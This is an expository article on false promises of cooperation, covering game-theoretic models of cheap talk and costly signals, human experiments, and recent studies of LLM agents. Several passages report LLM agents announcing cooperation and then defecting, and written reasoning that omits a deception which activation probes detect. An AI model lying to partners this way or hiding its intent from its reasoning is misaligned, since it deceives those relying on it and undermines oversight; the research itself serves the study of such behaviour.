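# False signals of cooperation between agents, and their effect on trust and reliability

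## Cooperation, defection and what counts as a false signal

Agents that work together often have to act before they can see what the others will do, so they rely on signals such as promises and past behaviour. An agent cooperates when it takes the action that serves the joint result, and defects when it takes the action that serves itself at the others' expense. A false signal of cooperation is a message or act that leads others to expect cooperation from an agent that intends to defect. Economists and biologists have studied false signals for decades. Computer scientists now study them too, because programs built on large language models (LLMs) have begun to negotiate and divide up work by sending one another messages.

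*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), a survey of what costless messages can achieve, gives a simple example. Susan and Roberto share an enterprise, and each chooses between high and low effort. Susan tells Roberto, "I will put in high effort; I expect you to do the same." If Roberto believes her and works hard, while Susan does not and never meant to, she benefits from his work without the trouble of doing the same.

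### Three games

An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm or a program. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent, and a game lists the payoffs for every combination of actions. In the games below, the agents choose at the same time and all know the payoffs. Susan and Roberto are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each cell gives Susan's payoff, then Roberto's.

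| | Roberto: high effort (cooperate) | Roberto: low effort (defect) |
|---|---|---|
| Susan: high effort (cooperate) | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| Susan: low effort (defect) | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

A best response is the action that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the others do. If Roberto works hard, Susan gets 7 by working and 8 by slacking. If he slacks, she gets 5 by working and 6 by slacking. Slacking is her best response in both cases, which makes it a dominant action, and it is dominant for Roberto too. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each agent's action is a best response to the others', so no agent gains by changing only its own action. The prisoner's dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both slack and get 6 each, although each would get 7 if both worked.

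A successful false promise raises Susan's payoff from 6 to 8 and lowers Roberto's from 6 to 5. But with these payoffs Roberto should slack even if he believes her, so the promise can exploit him only if he cares about something the table leaves out, such as repaying effort with effort or keeping a partner for next time. Many people do seem to care about such things. Farrell and Rabin note that experimental subjects often play the prisoner's dilemma as if they wanted to cooperate provided the other side does.

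In the stag hunt, which Farrell and Rabin take from the game theorist Robert Aumann, belief matters even to a purely selfish player. Artemis and Calliope each choose between hunting stag, which takes two hunters, and hunting rabbits, which one hunter can catch alone.

| | Calliope: stag (cooperate) | Calliope: rabbits (defect) |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis: stag (cooperate) | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis: rabbits (defect) | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

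Neither action is dominant. Stag is the best response to stag and rabbits to rabbits, so the game has two pure-strategy Nash equilibria, and a hunter's best choice depends on what she expects the other to do. If Calliope thinks Artemis will hunt stag with probability p, her expected payoff is 9p from stag and 8p + 7(1 − p) from rabbits, so stag is better only when p is above 7/8. If Artemis falsely promises to hunt stag and this raises p above 7/8, Calliope hunts stag and gets 0 instead of 7, while Artemis hunts rabbits and gets 8 instead of 7. Artemis would have gotten 9 by keeping her word, which bears on whether Calliope should believe her.

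A lone defector gets more than a mutual cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma but less in the stag hunt. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same four payoffs, 5, 3, 1 and 0, for both games and swaps only the top two.

For larger groups the usual model is the public goods game. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun et al., 2026) uses one with five LLM agents. Each agent gets 20 tokens a round and privately decides how many to put into a common pool, which the experimenters multiply by 1.6 and divide equally among all five. Each token given returns only 0.32 of a token to its giver, so giving nothing is the dominant action. Yet each agent ends the round with 32 tokens if they all give everything, compared with 20 if they all give nothing. If one agent keeps its tokens while the other four give all of theirs, it ends with 45.6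 and they end with 25.6 each. Agents can also cooperate partially, and a promise can be partly false, as when an agent announces 15 tokens and gives 8.

### Talk, costly signals and conduct

Susan's promise is cheap talk because making it has no direct effect on payoffs, it binds nobody, and Roberto cannot verify it when she makes it. Farrell and Rabin point out that talk still affects payoffs a good deal once somebody acts on it.

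A costly signal is informative only if sending it isn't worthwhile for those who lack the quality it signals. In the economist Michael Spence's classic example, a degree can show an employer that a worker is able, provided that less able workers would find the degree too much trouble for the wage it brings. Susan might similarly signal that she will work hard by buying equipment that pays for itself only if she does.

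Conduct is what an agent has already done where the other could see it. If Susan has worked hard in ten earlier ventures, Roberto may expect the same in the eleventh even if she says nothing. Each round of high effort earns Susan one unit less than slacking would. Conduct is also harder to interpret than a promise, because the receiver has to guess from past actions what the agent will do next.

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) describes two games that illustrate the difference messages can make. In each, a pair of LLM agents played 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In the game without messages, one agent defected in round 6 to probe its opponent. Each agent then kept responding to the other's last move, out of step, until both settled into permanent defection. In the game with messages, both agents defected in rounds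 16 and 17, then said they wanted to resume cooperation and did so in round 18. These are single games chosen as illustrations, but the mechanism is plausible because a message can announce that an agent will depart from its past conduct, which the conduct itself cannot do.

### The conditions for a false signal

A signal of cooperation is false if it leads the receiver to expect cooperation when the sender already intends to defect and stands to gain from the receiver acting on it.

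Something similar happened among the LLM agents in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In one game, the diner's dilemma, five agents split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish is worth 10 to the diner and costs 8; the cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. Ordering the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and only 1.2 to its share of the bill, so it is the dominant action. Yet everyone is better off if all order the cheap dish (3 each) than if all order the expensive one (2 each). When one Llama agent played with four GPT agents, the GPT agents mostly announced the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one, as they had privately planned. The Llama agent tended to follow the announcements and order the cheap dish. Its average payoff was 0.82 a round, compared with 2.37 for the GPT agents.

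A payoff gap alone does not prove deception, because an agent that keeps cooperating with open defectors also loses money. The Llama agent did even worse among four Claude agents, with a payoff of 0.02 against 2.62, although the majority's deception rate there was only 14%.

The condition about intention departs from much of the literature on AI. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton et al., 2021) adapts a definition that the biologists Searcy and Nowicki wrote for animal signals. A signal is deceptive if a receiver registers something, Y, from the signaller; if the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if Y meant X; and if X is not the case. This definition is functional, so applying it does not require establishing what the signaller believed or wanted, which is hard to do with an AI system. It also treats an untrue signal as a mistake rather than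 deception if the signaller does not benefit.

This test is too broad for promises to cooperate. An agent might sincerely promise to cooperate, only for a software fault to turn its choice into defection. The promise is then untrue, the partner has relied on it, and the sender collects its 8, so the case meets every condition even though nobody intended to deceive.

Later definitions exclude a sincere promise that the sender then fails to keep. *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) does so by requiring the receiver's belief to differ from the sender's. *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) requires a system to cause false beliefs systematically, which excludes a one-off fault. Requiring an intention to defect is more direct, but nobody can observe an intention. Intention here need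 not imply malice or inner experience, only that the sender was already set to defect when it sent the signal.

The gain can be one the sender only hopes for, since false signals often fail. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) had students in Barcelona play a prisoner's dilemma in which one member of each pair first filled in a note that began "I intend to play". Of 90 notes, 71 promised cooperation. In 59 of those 71 cases, both players then defected, so the receiver had not relied on the note and the sender gained nothing from it, whatever the sender had hoped for.

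### Four things that resemble it

*Open defection.* An agent that says it will defect, and then does, misleads nobody. *When Agents Lie* mixed Claude and GPT agents in the diner's dilemma. At first, both announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they announced the expensive meal and ordered it. Each agent's payoff stayed at 2 throughout, but their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to about 4 on a five-point scale. They had become more honest but no more cooperative. Seyedin and colleagues make a similar distinction between Grok, which contributed little when left alone but rarely broke its word, and Qwen, which promised specific sums and then withheld them.

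In the volunteer's dilemma, an agent gets 0 if it volunteers and 1 if it doesn't but somebody else does. If nobody volunteers, everybody gets −5. An agent might plan to volunteer, announce it, and then change its mind on hearing that another has offered. If the other drops out for the same reason, the result is as bad as if both had lied, even though both announcements were true when the agents made them. When GPT-5.2 broke an announcement in this game, it usually had not planned to.

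An agent's action can differ from its choice by accident. In the games run by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, the program flipped an agent's chosen action with a probability of 10%. The partner sees only the resulting action, so it cannot tell whether a defection was accidental or deliberate. The researchers can tell because they log the choice and the action separately.

A broken promise can help the group. Five Llama agents in the diner's dilemma broke nearly every announcement they made, announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, and averaged 2.99, where full cooperation gives 3.00. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows for such cases by sorting broken promises according to who gains, compared with what would have happened if everyone had kept their word. A deviation is selfish if the agent gains and the group loses, win-win if the agent gains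 and the group doesn't lose, altruistic if the group gains and the agent does not, and sabotaging if neither gains.

False signals of cooperation should normally be classed as selfish deviations. A badly judged one can count as sabotage, however, as when an agent backs out of volunteering in a round where nobody else has offered. The classification also does not measure intention. The experimenters assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same situations, and an agent can hardly have meant to mislead with a promise it did not choose.

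### Comparing plan, announcement and action

To get closer to intention, *When Agents Lie* adds a private stage. Each agent first writes down what it plans to do and what it will say. The agents then announce their actions in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements. Finally each agent sees all the announcements and chooses its action in private. The researchers compare the three records. For an agent that announces cooperation, the possible results are these:

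| Private plan | Announcement | Action | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | cooperate | fully honest |
| cooperate | cooperate | defect | impulsive deviation |
| defect | cooperate | defect | premeditated deception |
| defect | cooperate | cooperate | intended deceptive |

An agent's plan distinguishes premeditated deception from impulsive deviation, which a simple count of broken promises would lump together. But the labels depend only on whether the records of the agent's plan, announcement and action match. The Llama agents that planned to announce an expensive order and then place a cheap one therefore count as premeditated deceivers, even though they cost their companions nothing.

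An honest agent can also be labelled deceptive. In the El Farol game, agents benefit from going to a bar only if fewer than half the group go. One of five agents plans to go, then hears two others announce that they are going. It truthfully announces that it will stay at home, and it stays. This announcement counts as "intended deceptive" because it differs from the agent's original plan.

The plan is weaker evidence than it looks. The model writes it on request, and the request asks separately what the agent will do and what it will say, which may suggest that the two could differ. The experimenters then show the agent its plan before it makes its announcement and again before it acts, so some of the agreement between plan and action may come from the model following the plan it has just been shown. The researchers describe the premeditation as self-reported.

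An agent may be deceptive even if its plan or reasoning shows no sign of it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, a second model graded the reasoning behind each broken promise on a five-point scale, from no mention of the announcement, through neutral phrases such as "changing mind", to explicit strategic calculation. Most of the reasoning showed no awareness of breaking a promise. The model that broke the promise may not have intended to deceive, or it may have intended to without writing that down.

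Tirapongprasert and colleagues found a case of the latter sort. They instructed some agents to deceive, then trained a classifier to detect from the words of the agents' private reasoning when a promise of cooperation was a lie. That classifier did no better than chance, but one trained on the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, separated lies from sincere promises perfectly. The comparison included only 25 sincere promises among 1,261. The researchers also took the activations at the moment when the agent states its choice, so the classifier may have detected the coming action rather than deceit. Even so, the network had already computed something that was missing from the written reasoning.

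Charness used a simpler method with human players. In one version of a stag hunt experiment, senders had to mark their action on a decision sheet before they wrote their message. If a player marked rabbits and then promised stag, the message was therefore false when it was written, and a later change of mind can't explain it. The method doesn't show why the player marked rabbits, which may have been from greed or from fear of hunting stag alone.

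## When a costless promise to cooperate can be believed

A receiver learns something from a costless message only if senders in different situations want to send different messages. If an agent that will cooperate and an agent that will defect both gain from promising cooperation, both will promise it, and the receiver learns nothing. Economists first worked this out for reports of fact, where the sender knows something it cannot change. Statements of intent are harder to judge, because the sender has not acted yet and the receiver's trust may change what the sender wants to do.

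### Reports of fact

Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant who knows her own ability and an employer who doesn't, and who will set her pay and duties according to what it believes. She wants the employer to think her somewhat abler than she is, but not so able that it gives her a job she cannot handle. Partners dividing up a joint task are in a similar position if each wants to overstate, within limits, how much it can do.

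The standard model of this situation comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its simplest version, the fact is a number θ, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender knows θ and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action a, also a number. The receiver's loss is (a − θ)², so it wants an action equal to θ. The sender's loss is (a − θ − b)², so it wants an action equal to θ + b. The bias b is positive, and both sides know its value.

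Exact honesty cannot last here. If b is 0.1 and the receiver takes every report at face value, a sender at 0.5 will report 0.6. If the receiver subtracts 0.1 from every report, the sender will report 0.7, and a larger discount does not solve the problem. But this argument assumes that messages have precise meanings. Farrell and Rabin point out that if the receiver distinguishes only a few broad claims, the smallest available exaggeration may be too large to benefit the sender.

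Suppose there are two messages, "low" for values of θ below some cut x and "high" for values above it. A receiver who hears "low" does best to choose the midpoint of that range, x/2. On hearing "high" it chooses (1 + x)/2. The arrangement is stable only if a sender exactly at the cut is indifferent between the two messages, which means that its favourite action, x + b, lies halfway between the two actions:

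x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], and therefore x = ½ − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and the receiver chooses 0.15 after hearing "low" and 0.65 after hearing "high". A sender at 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 from both actions. A sender at 0.25 wants 0.35. It would like to exaggerate slightly, but its only possible lie is "high", which leads to an action 0.3 above what it wants. It truthfully says "low" because the resulting action is only 0.2 below what it wants.

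More messages are possible when the bias is smaller. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of course notes from MIT, applies the same indifference condition to every cut and finds that each one satisfies

next cut = 2 × this cut − previous cut + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it, so claims become vaguer as they become more flattering. If the lowest interval has length d, then N intervals fill the line from 0 to 1 when

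Nd + 2N(N − 1)b = 1.

Since d has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. Two intervals require 4b to be below 1 and three require 12b to be, so a bias of 0.1 allows two but not three. If b is 0.25 or more, there is only one interval, and the receiver learns from the message only that θ is between 0 and 1, which it already knew.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Receiver's average loss |
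|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

The sender loses from this vagueness too, so even a biased sender can have reason to want its own lies ruled out. Its average loss is the receiver's plus b². With a bias of 0.1, it loses 0.041 when two messages are in use and 0.093 when no message carries meaning. If it could bind itself to report θ exactly, it would lose only 0.010. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, makes the general point that a sender sometimes does worse than it would if it could commit to telling the truth.

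### Babbling

Whatever the bias, there is another stable outcome in which messages mean nothing. If the sender's messages are unrelated to the facts, the receiver is right to ignore them, and a sender who is ignored has no reason to choose its messages carefully. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and it exists even when the two sides want exactly the same thing.

When the sender's and receiver's interests are perfectly opposed, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Crawford explains that any response that helped the receiver would hurt the sender, who would then stop sending the message that prompted it.

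Farrell and Rabin think that babbling is a sensible prediction only where the sender has a reason to lie. They consider it absurd to expect babbling between people who share a language and an interest in being understood. Listeners start from the ordinary meaning of a message and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" They may end up doubting the message, but they should still understand what it says.

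Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, propose a formal condition that has a similar effect. They discard an equilibrium if a sender at the very bottom of the scale would gain by revealing its position. With b = 0.1 again, a sender at θ = 0 wants 0.1, but under babbling the receiver always chooses 0.5. If the sender could reveal its position, the receiver would choose 0, which is 0.1 away from what the sender wants instead of 0.4. Babbling therefore fails the condition. With two messages in use, the same sender gets 0.15, which is only 0.05 away from what it wants, so it would not gain by revealing its position. In this version of the model, only the equilibrium with the most intervals survives.

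The condition is plausible because a sender known to exaggerate should be easy to believe when it reports the lowest possible value. Likewise, an agent should be easy to believe when it says it will contribute nothing.

### Two tests for a promise

Ability is fixed before the applicant speaks, but Susan can still decide how hard to work after she promises. Farrell and Rabin therefore apply two tests to statements of intent. A message is self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. It is self-committing if the sender would want to carry it out once the receiver believed it.

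Some messages are both self-signalling and self-committing. Suppose Susan and Roberto want to eat together and do not much mind where, and Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." Her message is self-signalling because she would gain nothing by sending Roberto to a restaurant where she will not be. It is self-committing because, once she thinks he is on his way to Eatery 2, she wants to go there too.

Susan's promise of high effort in the prisoner's dilemma fails both tests. Roberto's effort raises her payoff by 2 whatever she does, from 5 to 7 if she works and from 6 to 8 if she slacks, so she wants him to believe the promise whether or not it is true. If he believes it and works, she gets 8 by slacking and 7 by keeping her word.

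In the stag hunt, Artemis's promise to hunt stag is self-committing but not self-signalling. It is self-committing because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag too, Artemis gets 9 from stag and only 8 from rabbits. It is not self-signalling because Artemis would want Calliope to believe it even if she planned to hunt rabbits, since she would then get 8 if Calliope hunted stag and only 7 if Calliope hunted rabbits.

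Calliope stands to lose a good deal if she wrongly believes Artemis's promise, because hunting stag is her better choice only if she is more than 7/8 sure that Artemis will come.

### Aumann's argument and the reply

Aumann (1990) concluded in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* that a promise of this kind is worthless. Artemis wants Calliope to hunt stag whether or not she plans to hunt it herself, so she will promise to hunt stag either way. Her promise therefore shows only what she would like Calliope to do, which Calliope already knew from the payoffs. In Aumann's words, an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

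Suppose Calliope initially thinks there is a 60% chance that Artemis will hunt stag. If all stag hunters and all rabbit hunters make the promise, hearing it leaves her estimate at 60%, and she should hunt rabbits. If all stag hunters but only a fraction r of rabbit hunters make it, her estimate on hearing it becomes 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4r). She should hunt stag only if this is above 7/8, which requires r to be below about 0.21. About four in five would-be rabbit hunters would therefore have to refrain from lying, even though the lie itself would not reduce their payoff.

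Farrell and Rabin find Aumann's argument forceful but suspect that talk would still do much to help the two hunters coordinate on hunting the stag. They compare it with one firm's proposal to a rival that both cut their output. If each firm will punish cheating by returning to full production, and both care enough about future profits, the agreement is an equilibrium. The proposal is therefore self-committing but not self-signalling, since a firm that means to cheat would also like its rival to cut back. By Aumann's reasoning, such proposals should be harmless. Yet antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices, and experiments generally support the suspicion behind the law that such talk has an effect.

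Another reason to doubt Aumann's conclusion depends on when Artemis decides what to do. Joseph Farrell argued in 1988 that Aumann's criticism is compelling if she chooses her action before her message, but that matters are much less clear if she speaks first. If she has promised to hunt stag and expects Calliope to believe her, she does best to hunt stag. She should break her word only if she thinks the chance that Calliope will join the hunt is below 7/8. So people have a motive to make a false promise in the stag hunt only if they doubt that it will work.

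Charness remarks that it is internally consistent for the hunters to expect promises to count or to expect them to be empty, and that whether promises count depends on which of these both hunters believe. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is not credible whatever the players believe, because Susan gains 1 by breaking it whether or not Roberto trusts her.

### What people do with promises they need not keep

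Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) tested Aumann's argument directly in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* Students played ten rounds through computer terminals, each round against a different opponent. In the sessions with messages, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose" and saw each other's answers, then chose freely.

The researchers compared two stag hunts. In both, two stag hunters got 1,000 points each and a lone stag hunter got nothing. In the first game, a player who hunted rabbits got 800 points whatever the other did, and so had nothing to gain by luring the other to the stag. In the second, a rabbit hunter got 900 points if the other hunted the stag and 700 if not, so Aumann's argument applies only to that game.

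Players promised to hunt stag about equally often in the two games, but they kept their agreements far less often in the game where Aumann's argument applied. In that game, 130 pairs agreed on stag and only 32 (25%) carried out the agreement, compared with 137 of 148 pairs (93%) in the other game. Players in the game where the argument applied announced stag 81% of the time but hunted it only 42% of the time. Messages still had some effect, since players who could not send them hunted stag only 19% of the time.

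A player must also be surer that the other will hunt stag before doing the same in the game with the temptation (87.5% sure) than in the game without it (80%). This difference probably explains little of the gap, because players behaved nearly the same way in both games when there were no messages.

In the game with the temptation, only 26% of broken promises followed a partner's announcement of rabbits, compared with 75% in the other game. When both players had promised stag, each then hunted it about half the time. Against such partners, hunting stag earns about 500 points on average and hunting rabbits about 800. Clark and colleagues calculate that, given how the others played, the most profitable strategy was to signal cooperation falsely every time, by announcing stag and hunting rabbits.

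Credible promises alone did not lead players to the best outcome either. In a third game, a rabbit hunter was better off if the partner hunted rabbits too, so a promise to hunt stag was believable on both tests, but players made it only about half the time. Hunting rabbits together paid 900, and many players seem to have used their messages to secure that safe result instead of trying for the 1,000 from hunting stag together.

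Charness got a far more favourable result with a stag hunt in Barcelona. As in his prisoner's dilemma, only one player in each pair sent a written note. Of 330 notes, 315 promised stag, and in 282 of those cases both players then hunted it. Senders broke 19 of the promises, and in 15 of those cases the receiver hunted stag alone. Without notes, both players hunted stag in only 16% of pairings.

When Charness repeated his experiment with the Manchester payoffs, all 120 senders promised stag and both players hunted it 101 times (84%), so the payoffs do not explain the difference from Manchester. His experiment still differed in that only one player sent a message, the messages were on paper, and the students came from another country. One-way messages may be easier to follow, since neither player has to interpret two simultaneous claims. In *Communication in Games*, a survey of such experiments,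 Agranov finds that one-way messages are highly effective in stag hunts and that two-way messages give less consistent results. But two-way messages can work better. In an earlier experiment led by Russell Cooper, where rabbits paid a fixed 800, both players hunted stag 53% of the time after one-way messages and 90% after two-way messages.

| Game | Senders promising to cooperate | Promises kept | Both cooperated after the promise |
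|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, no gain from luring the partner | 86% | 87% | 93%* |
| Clark and colleagues, gain from luring the partner | 81% | 45% | 25%* |
| Charness, stag hunt | 95% | 94% | 90% |
| Charness, stag hunt, action chosen before message | 82% | 57% | 46% |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | 79% | 10% | 1% |

*After promises from both players.

The prisoner's dilemma results come close to babbling. In Charness's table of outcomes, 7 of the 71 senders who promised to cooperate did so (10%), and 2 of the 19 who announced that they would defect cooperated (11%). A receiver could learn almost nothing about a sender's action from the note, and receivers behaved as if they knew this. Of the receivers, 6 of 71 cooperated after a promise (8%), and 3 of 19 after an announcement of defection (16%). The text of Charness's paper gives slightly higher rates of cooperation after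 a promise than the table does, at 12% for senders and 10% for receivers.

Charness tested Farrell's point about timing by running a version in which senders chose their action before writing the note, and receivers knew this. Senders promised stag in 147 of 180 cases, but they had chosen it in only 84 of those 147 (57%). The paper's text gives 52% for senders and receivers together, but the figures in its table work out to 57% for the two together as well. Both players hunted stag in 38% of all pairings, down from 86% when the note came first.

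These figures directly test Aumann's claim that rabbit hunters will promise stag. Of the 95 senders who had already chosen rabbits, 63 promised stag and 32 admitted to rabbits. Because two-thirds of them lied, a promise of stag was a poor guide to what the sender had chosen. An announcement of rabbits was an excellent guide, since 32 of the 33 senders who made one had chosen rabbits.

Results varied widely between groups. Charness rematched players within groups of six. When a note promised to hunt stag, senders and receivers in one group did so in all 60 choices, while those in another did so in only 3 of 46. Two groups ended up hunting stag almost every time, and two ended up hunting rabbits almost every time. This would happen if promises worked only where people expected them to. Because players in the same group influenced one another, the experiment also has few independent observations.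 On the strictest statistical test, results when senders chose their action first differed significantly from results when they wrote the note first, but not from results without notes.

Theory gives no obvious reason why the order should matter so much, since the receiver has the same information either way. Crawford (2017), in *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication*, suggests that Aumann's argument assumes too much about what players expect of one another, and that few people will suppose a message has no influence at all. He prefers a model in which people reason only a few steps ahead. When only one player sends a message, the least sophisticated strategic sender hunts rabbits and says so. A sender who thinks one step further expects the receiver to believe a promise to hunt stag, and so promises stag and hunts it. Neither sender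 lies, which fits the results with the note written first quite well. The model also predicts that messages from both players will work even better, but in Manchester they worked much worse.

### Why people keep promises at a cost to themselves

All of this assumes that a lie costs the liar nothing. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) drops that assumption from the Crawford and Sobel model. The sender's cost grows with the distance between its claim and the truth, and is multiplied by a number k that measures how costly lying is. The cost might be a penalty if an audit uncovers the lie, the labour of falsifying accounts, or a dislike of lying.

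In this model, almost every sender exaggerates, and the receiver expects this and discounts the claims. A sender that told the truth would look worse than it is, so it has to exaggerate too. Senders low on the scale each make a different inflated claim, so the receiver can still tell them apart. Those near the top have less room to exaggerate, so many make the same highest claims and the receiver cannot distinguish them. More senders do this as k, the penalty for lying, shrinks towards zero, while claims approach the truth as k grows. A promise of complete cooperation resembles a claim at the top of the scale, so by this reasoning it would be the least informative promise an agent can make, even where lying is penalized.

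The same idea applies to Susan's promise. She gains 1 by slacking, so if she would lose more than 1 by breaking her word, through guilt or anything else, she will keep it, and the promise is self-committing. Roberto cannot see how much she would lose, so how far he can rely on the promise depends on how many people in Susan's place would lose that much. Even if he trusts her, he still needs his own reason to work.

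Charness's students seem to have had very little reluctance to break a written promise. In his prisoner's dilemma, nine in ten senders broke their word, though defecting gained them only the equivalent of about 20 US cents if the partner cooperated and 40 if the partner defected. Charness ran this game partly to find out whether the senders in his stag hunts had kept their promises because they felt bound by a written note, and evidently the note alone did not bind them.

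Even a tiny dislike of lying could matter in the stag hunt. A player who plans to hunt rabbit has no reason to promise to hunt stag if she expects the receiver to ignore her. If she expects the receiver to believe her, she does better to hunt stag and keep her promise. Charness cites a model by the economist Sjaak Hurkens which implies that an arbitrarily small dislike of lying is enough to get both players to hunt stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, the dislike has to outweigh the whole gain from defecting.

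Some people may also value mutual cooperation for its own sake. If joint effort were worth 2 more to both Susan and Roberto than the table shows, each would get 9 from working together and 8 from slacking while the other worked. The prisoner's dilemma would then become a fairly safe stag hunt, in which each does better by working whenever the other is more likely than not to work. A promise would not have to be very reliable to make working the better choice.

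*Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) reviewed 35 years of prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that people usually cooperated more than purely selfish players would. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 estimates of how much communication raises cooperation and found a large average effect of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who can communicate cooperates more than about 84% of those who cannot. The effect was stronger in larger groups, even though a promise might be expected to reassure people less when many others could still defect.

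Those averages cover very different kinds of communication. In Balliet's analysis, the effect was 1.21 standard deviations for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. According to Agranov's survey, messages have little or no effect on cooperation in social dilemmas when players can only state which action they intend to take, as in Charness's experiment. Free-form writing increases cooperation more, and conversation in person increases it most. In a related game described in the survey, one player must decide whether to trust another who could take advantage of that trust. Messages the second player had composed somewhat increased the first player's trust, but the ready-made sentence "I promise to choose Roll" (the cooperative action) did not.

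This pattern is hard to explain if people cooperate because they dislike breaking promises, since a ready-made promise can be broken like any other. It fits better with the idea that receivers use conversation to judge what sort of person they are dealing with. In *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) tried to separate the possible causes. Face-to-face communication raised cooperation in their experiment by 56 percentage points, and they attribute roughly 74% of the increase to people recognising whether their opponent was the cooperative type and acting accordingly. The remaining quarter or so covers all other causes, including reluctance to break a promise and the closeness that comes from having met.

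## How defectors copy the signals of cooperators

A promise to work hard is weak evidence that someone will, because a slacker can make the same promise with no effort or expense. A signal that takes time, effort or money to send might be better evidence. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) studies such signals in hiring, where an employer has to take on a worker before finding out how productive the worker is.

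In a common textbook version of Spence's model, half the workers are able and produce 10 each, and the other half produce nothing. Employers cannot tell the two kinds apart, and competition makes them pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce. Education adds nothing to output, but each unit of it costs an able worker 1 and a less able worker 2. Suppose employers pay 10 to anyone with at least 6 units and nothing to anyone else. An able worker spends 6 to earn 10, for a gain of 4. A less able worker would have to spend 12 to earn the same 10, so she doesn't study. Employers' expectations therefore prove correct, and they have no reason to change the rule.

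This is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which different kinds of sender give different signals. The same model also has pooling equilibria, in which they all give the same signal. In one, employers ignore education, so they pay everyone the average of 5 and nobody studies. In another, everyone buys 2 units of education because employers would assume that anyone with less was unproductive. Employers then learn nothing from education even though workers pay for it, so cost alone does not make a signal informative.

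### What the signal has to cost a defector

Suppose Roberto is a conditional cooperator, someone who works hard if he expects his partner to do the same. Susan may be a conditional cooperator too, or a defector who always slacks. If she sends a certain signal, Roberto trusts her and works hard. Otherwise he slacks. Without the signal, both slack and Susan gets 6. With it, she gets 7 if she is a cooperator and 8 if she is a defector, not counting what she gives up to send it. Roberto's trust is therefore worth 1 to a cooperator and 2 to a defector.

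| Price of the signal, the same for everyone | Cooperator's net gain | Defector's net gain | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | both |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | defectors only |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | nobody |

If the signal costs everyone 1.5, cooperators stop sending it and defectors continue. No uniform price can exclude defectors without also excluding cooperators, because a defector will always pay more for Roberto's trust than a cooperator will. The signal separates them only if it costs cooperators at most 1 and defectors at least 2.

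Some evidence suggests that defectors compete harder for trust. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes a laboratory experiment in which people could choose whom to play with. They chose intending defectors more often than intending cooperators, unless the rules made it likely that they would meet cooperators. One would expect this if persuasion takes effort and defectors have more to gain from it.

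Quillien gives the general condition for a costly signal to be reliable: the benefit of sending it, minus the cost, should be higher for honest senders than for liars. The cost to honest senders can be small. For example, a signal that had no cost for cooperators and a cost of 2 for defectors would still separate them. Biologists used to stress the waste involved in signals such as elaborate plumage, but later theory puts more weight on the cost of cheating, as Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026) point out in *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*.

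Susan can get close to this by buying equipment that is useful only to someone who works hard. If it costs 2.5 and saves a hard worker 2, a cooperator pays a net 0.5 and a defector pays the full 2.5. *Cooperation investments* models such purchases, along with less commercial investments such as learning about a partner's hobbies or a community's norms. These investments make the investor a better partner, and they are also honest signals when the money or effort they require deters would-be cheaters.

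A signal that lowers everyone's payoff equally can also separate cooperators from defectors if the partners expect to deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose Susan and Roberto plan five ventures, and Roberto will stop working for good if she ever slacks. Susan gains 5 from his trust if she always works hard, but only 2 if she slacks at once. A signal that lowers her payoff by 3 is therefore worthwhile in the first case but not the second. The signal fails to screen out a defector who works hard four times and slacks in the last venture, because she gains 6.

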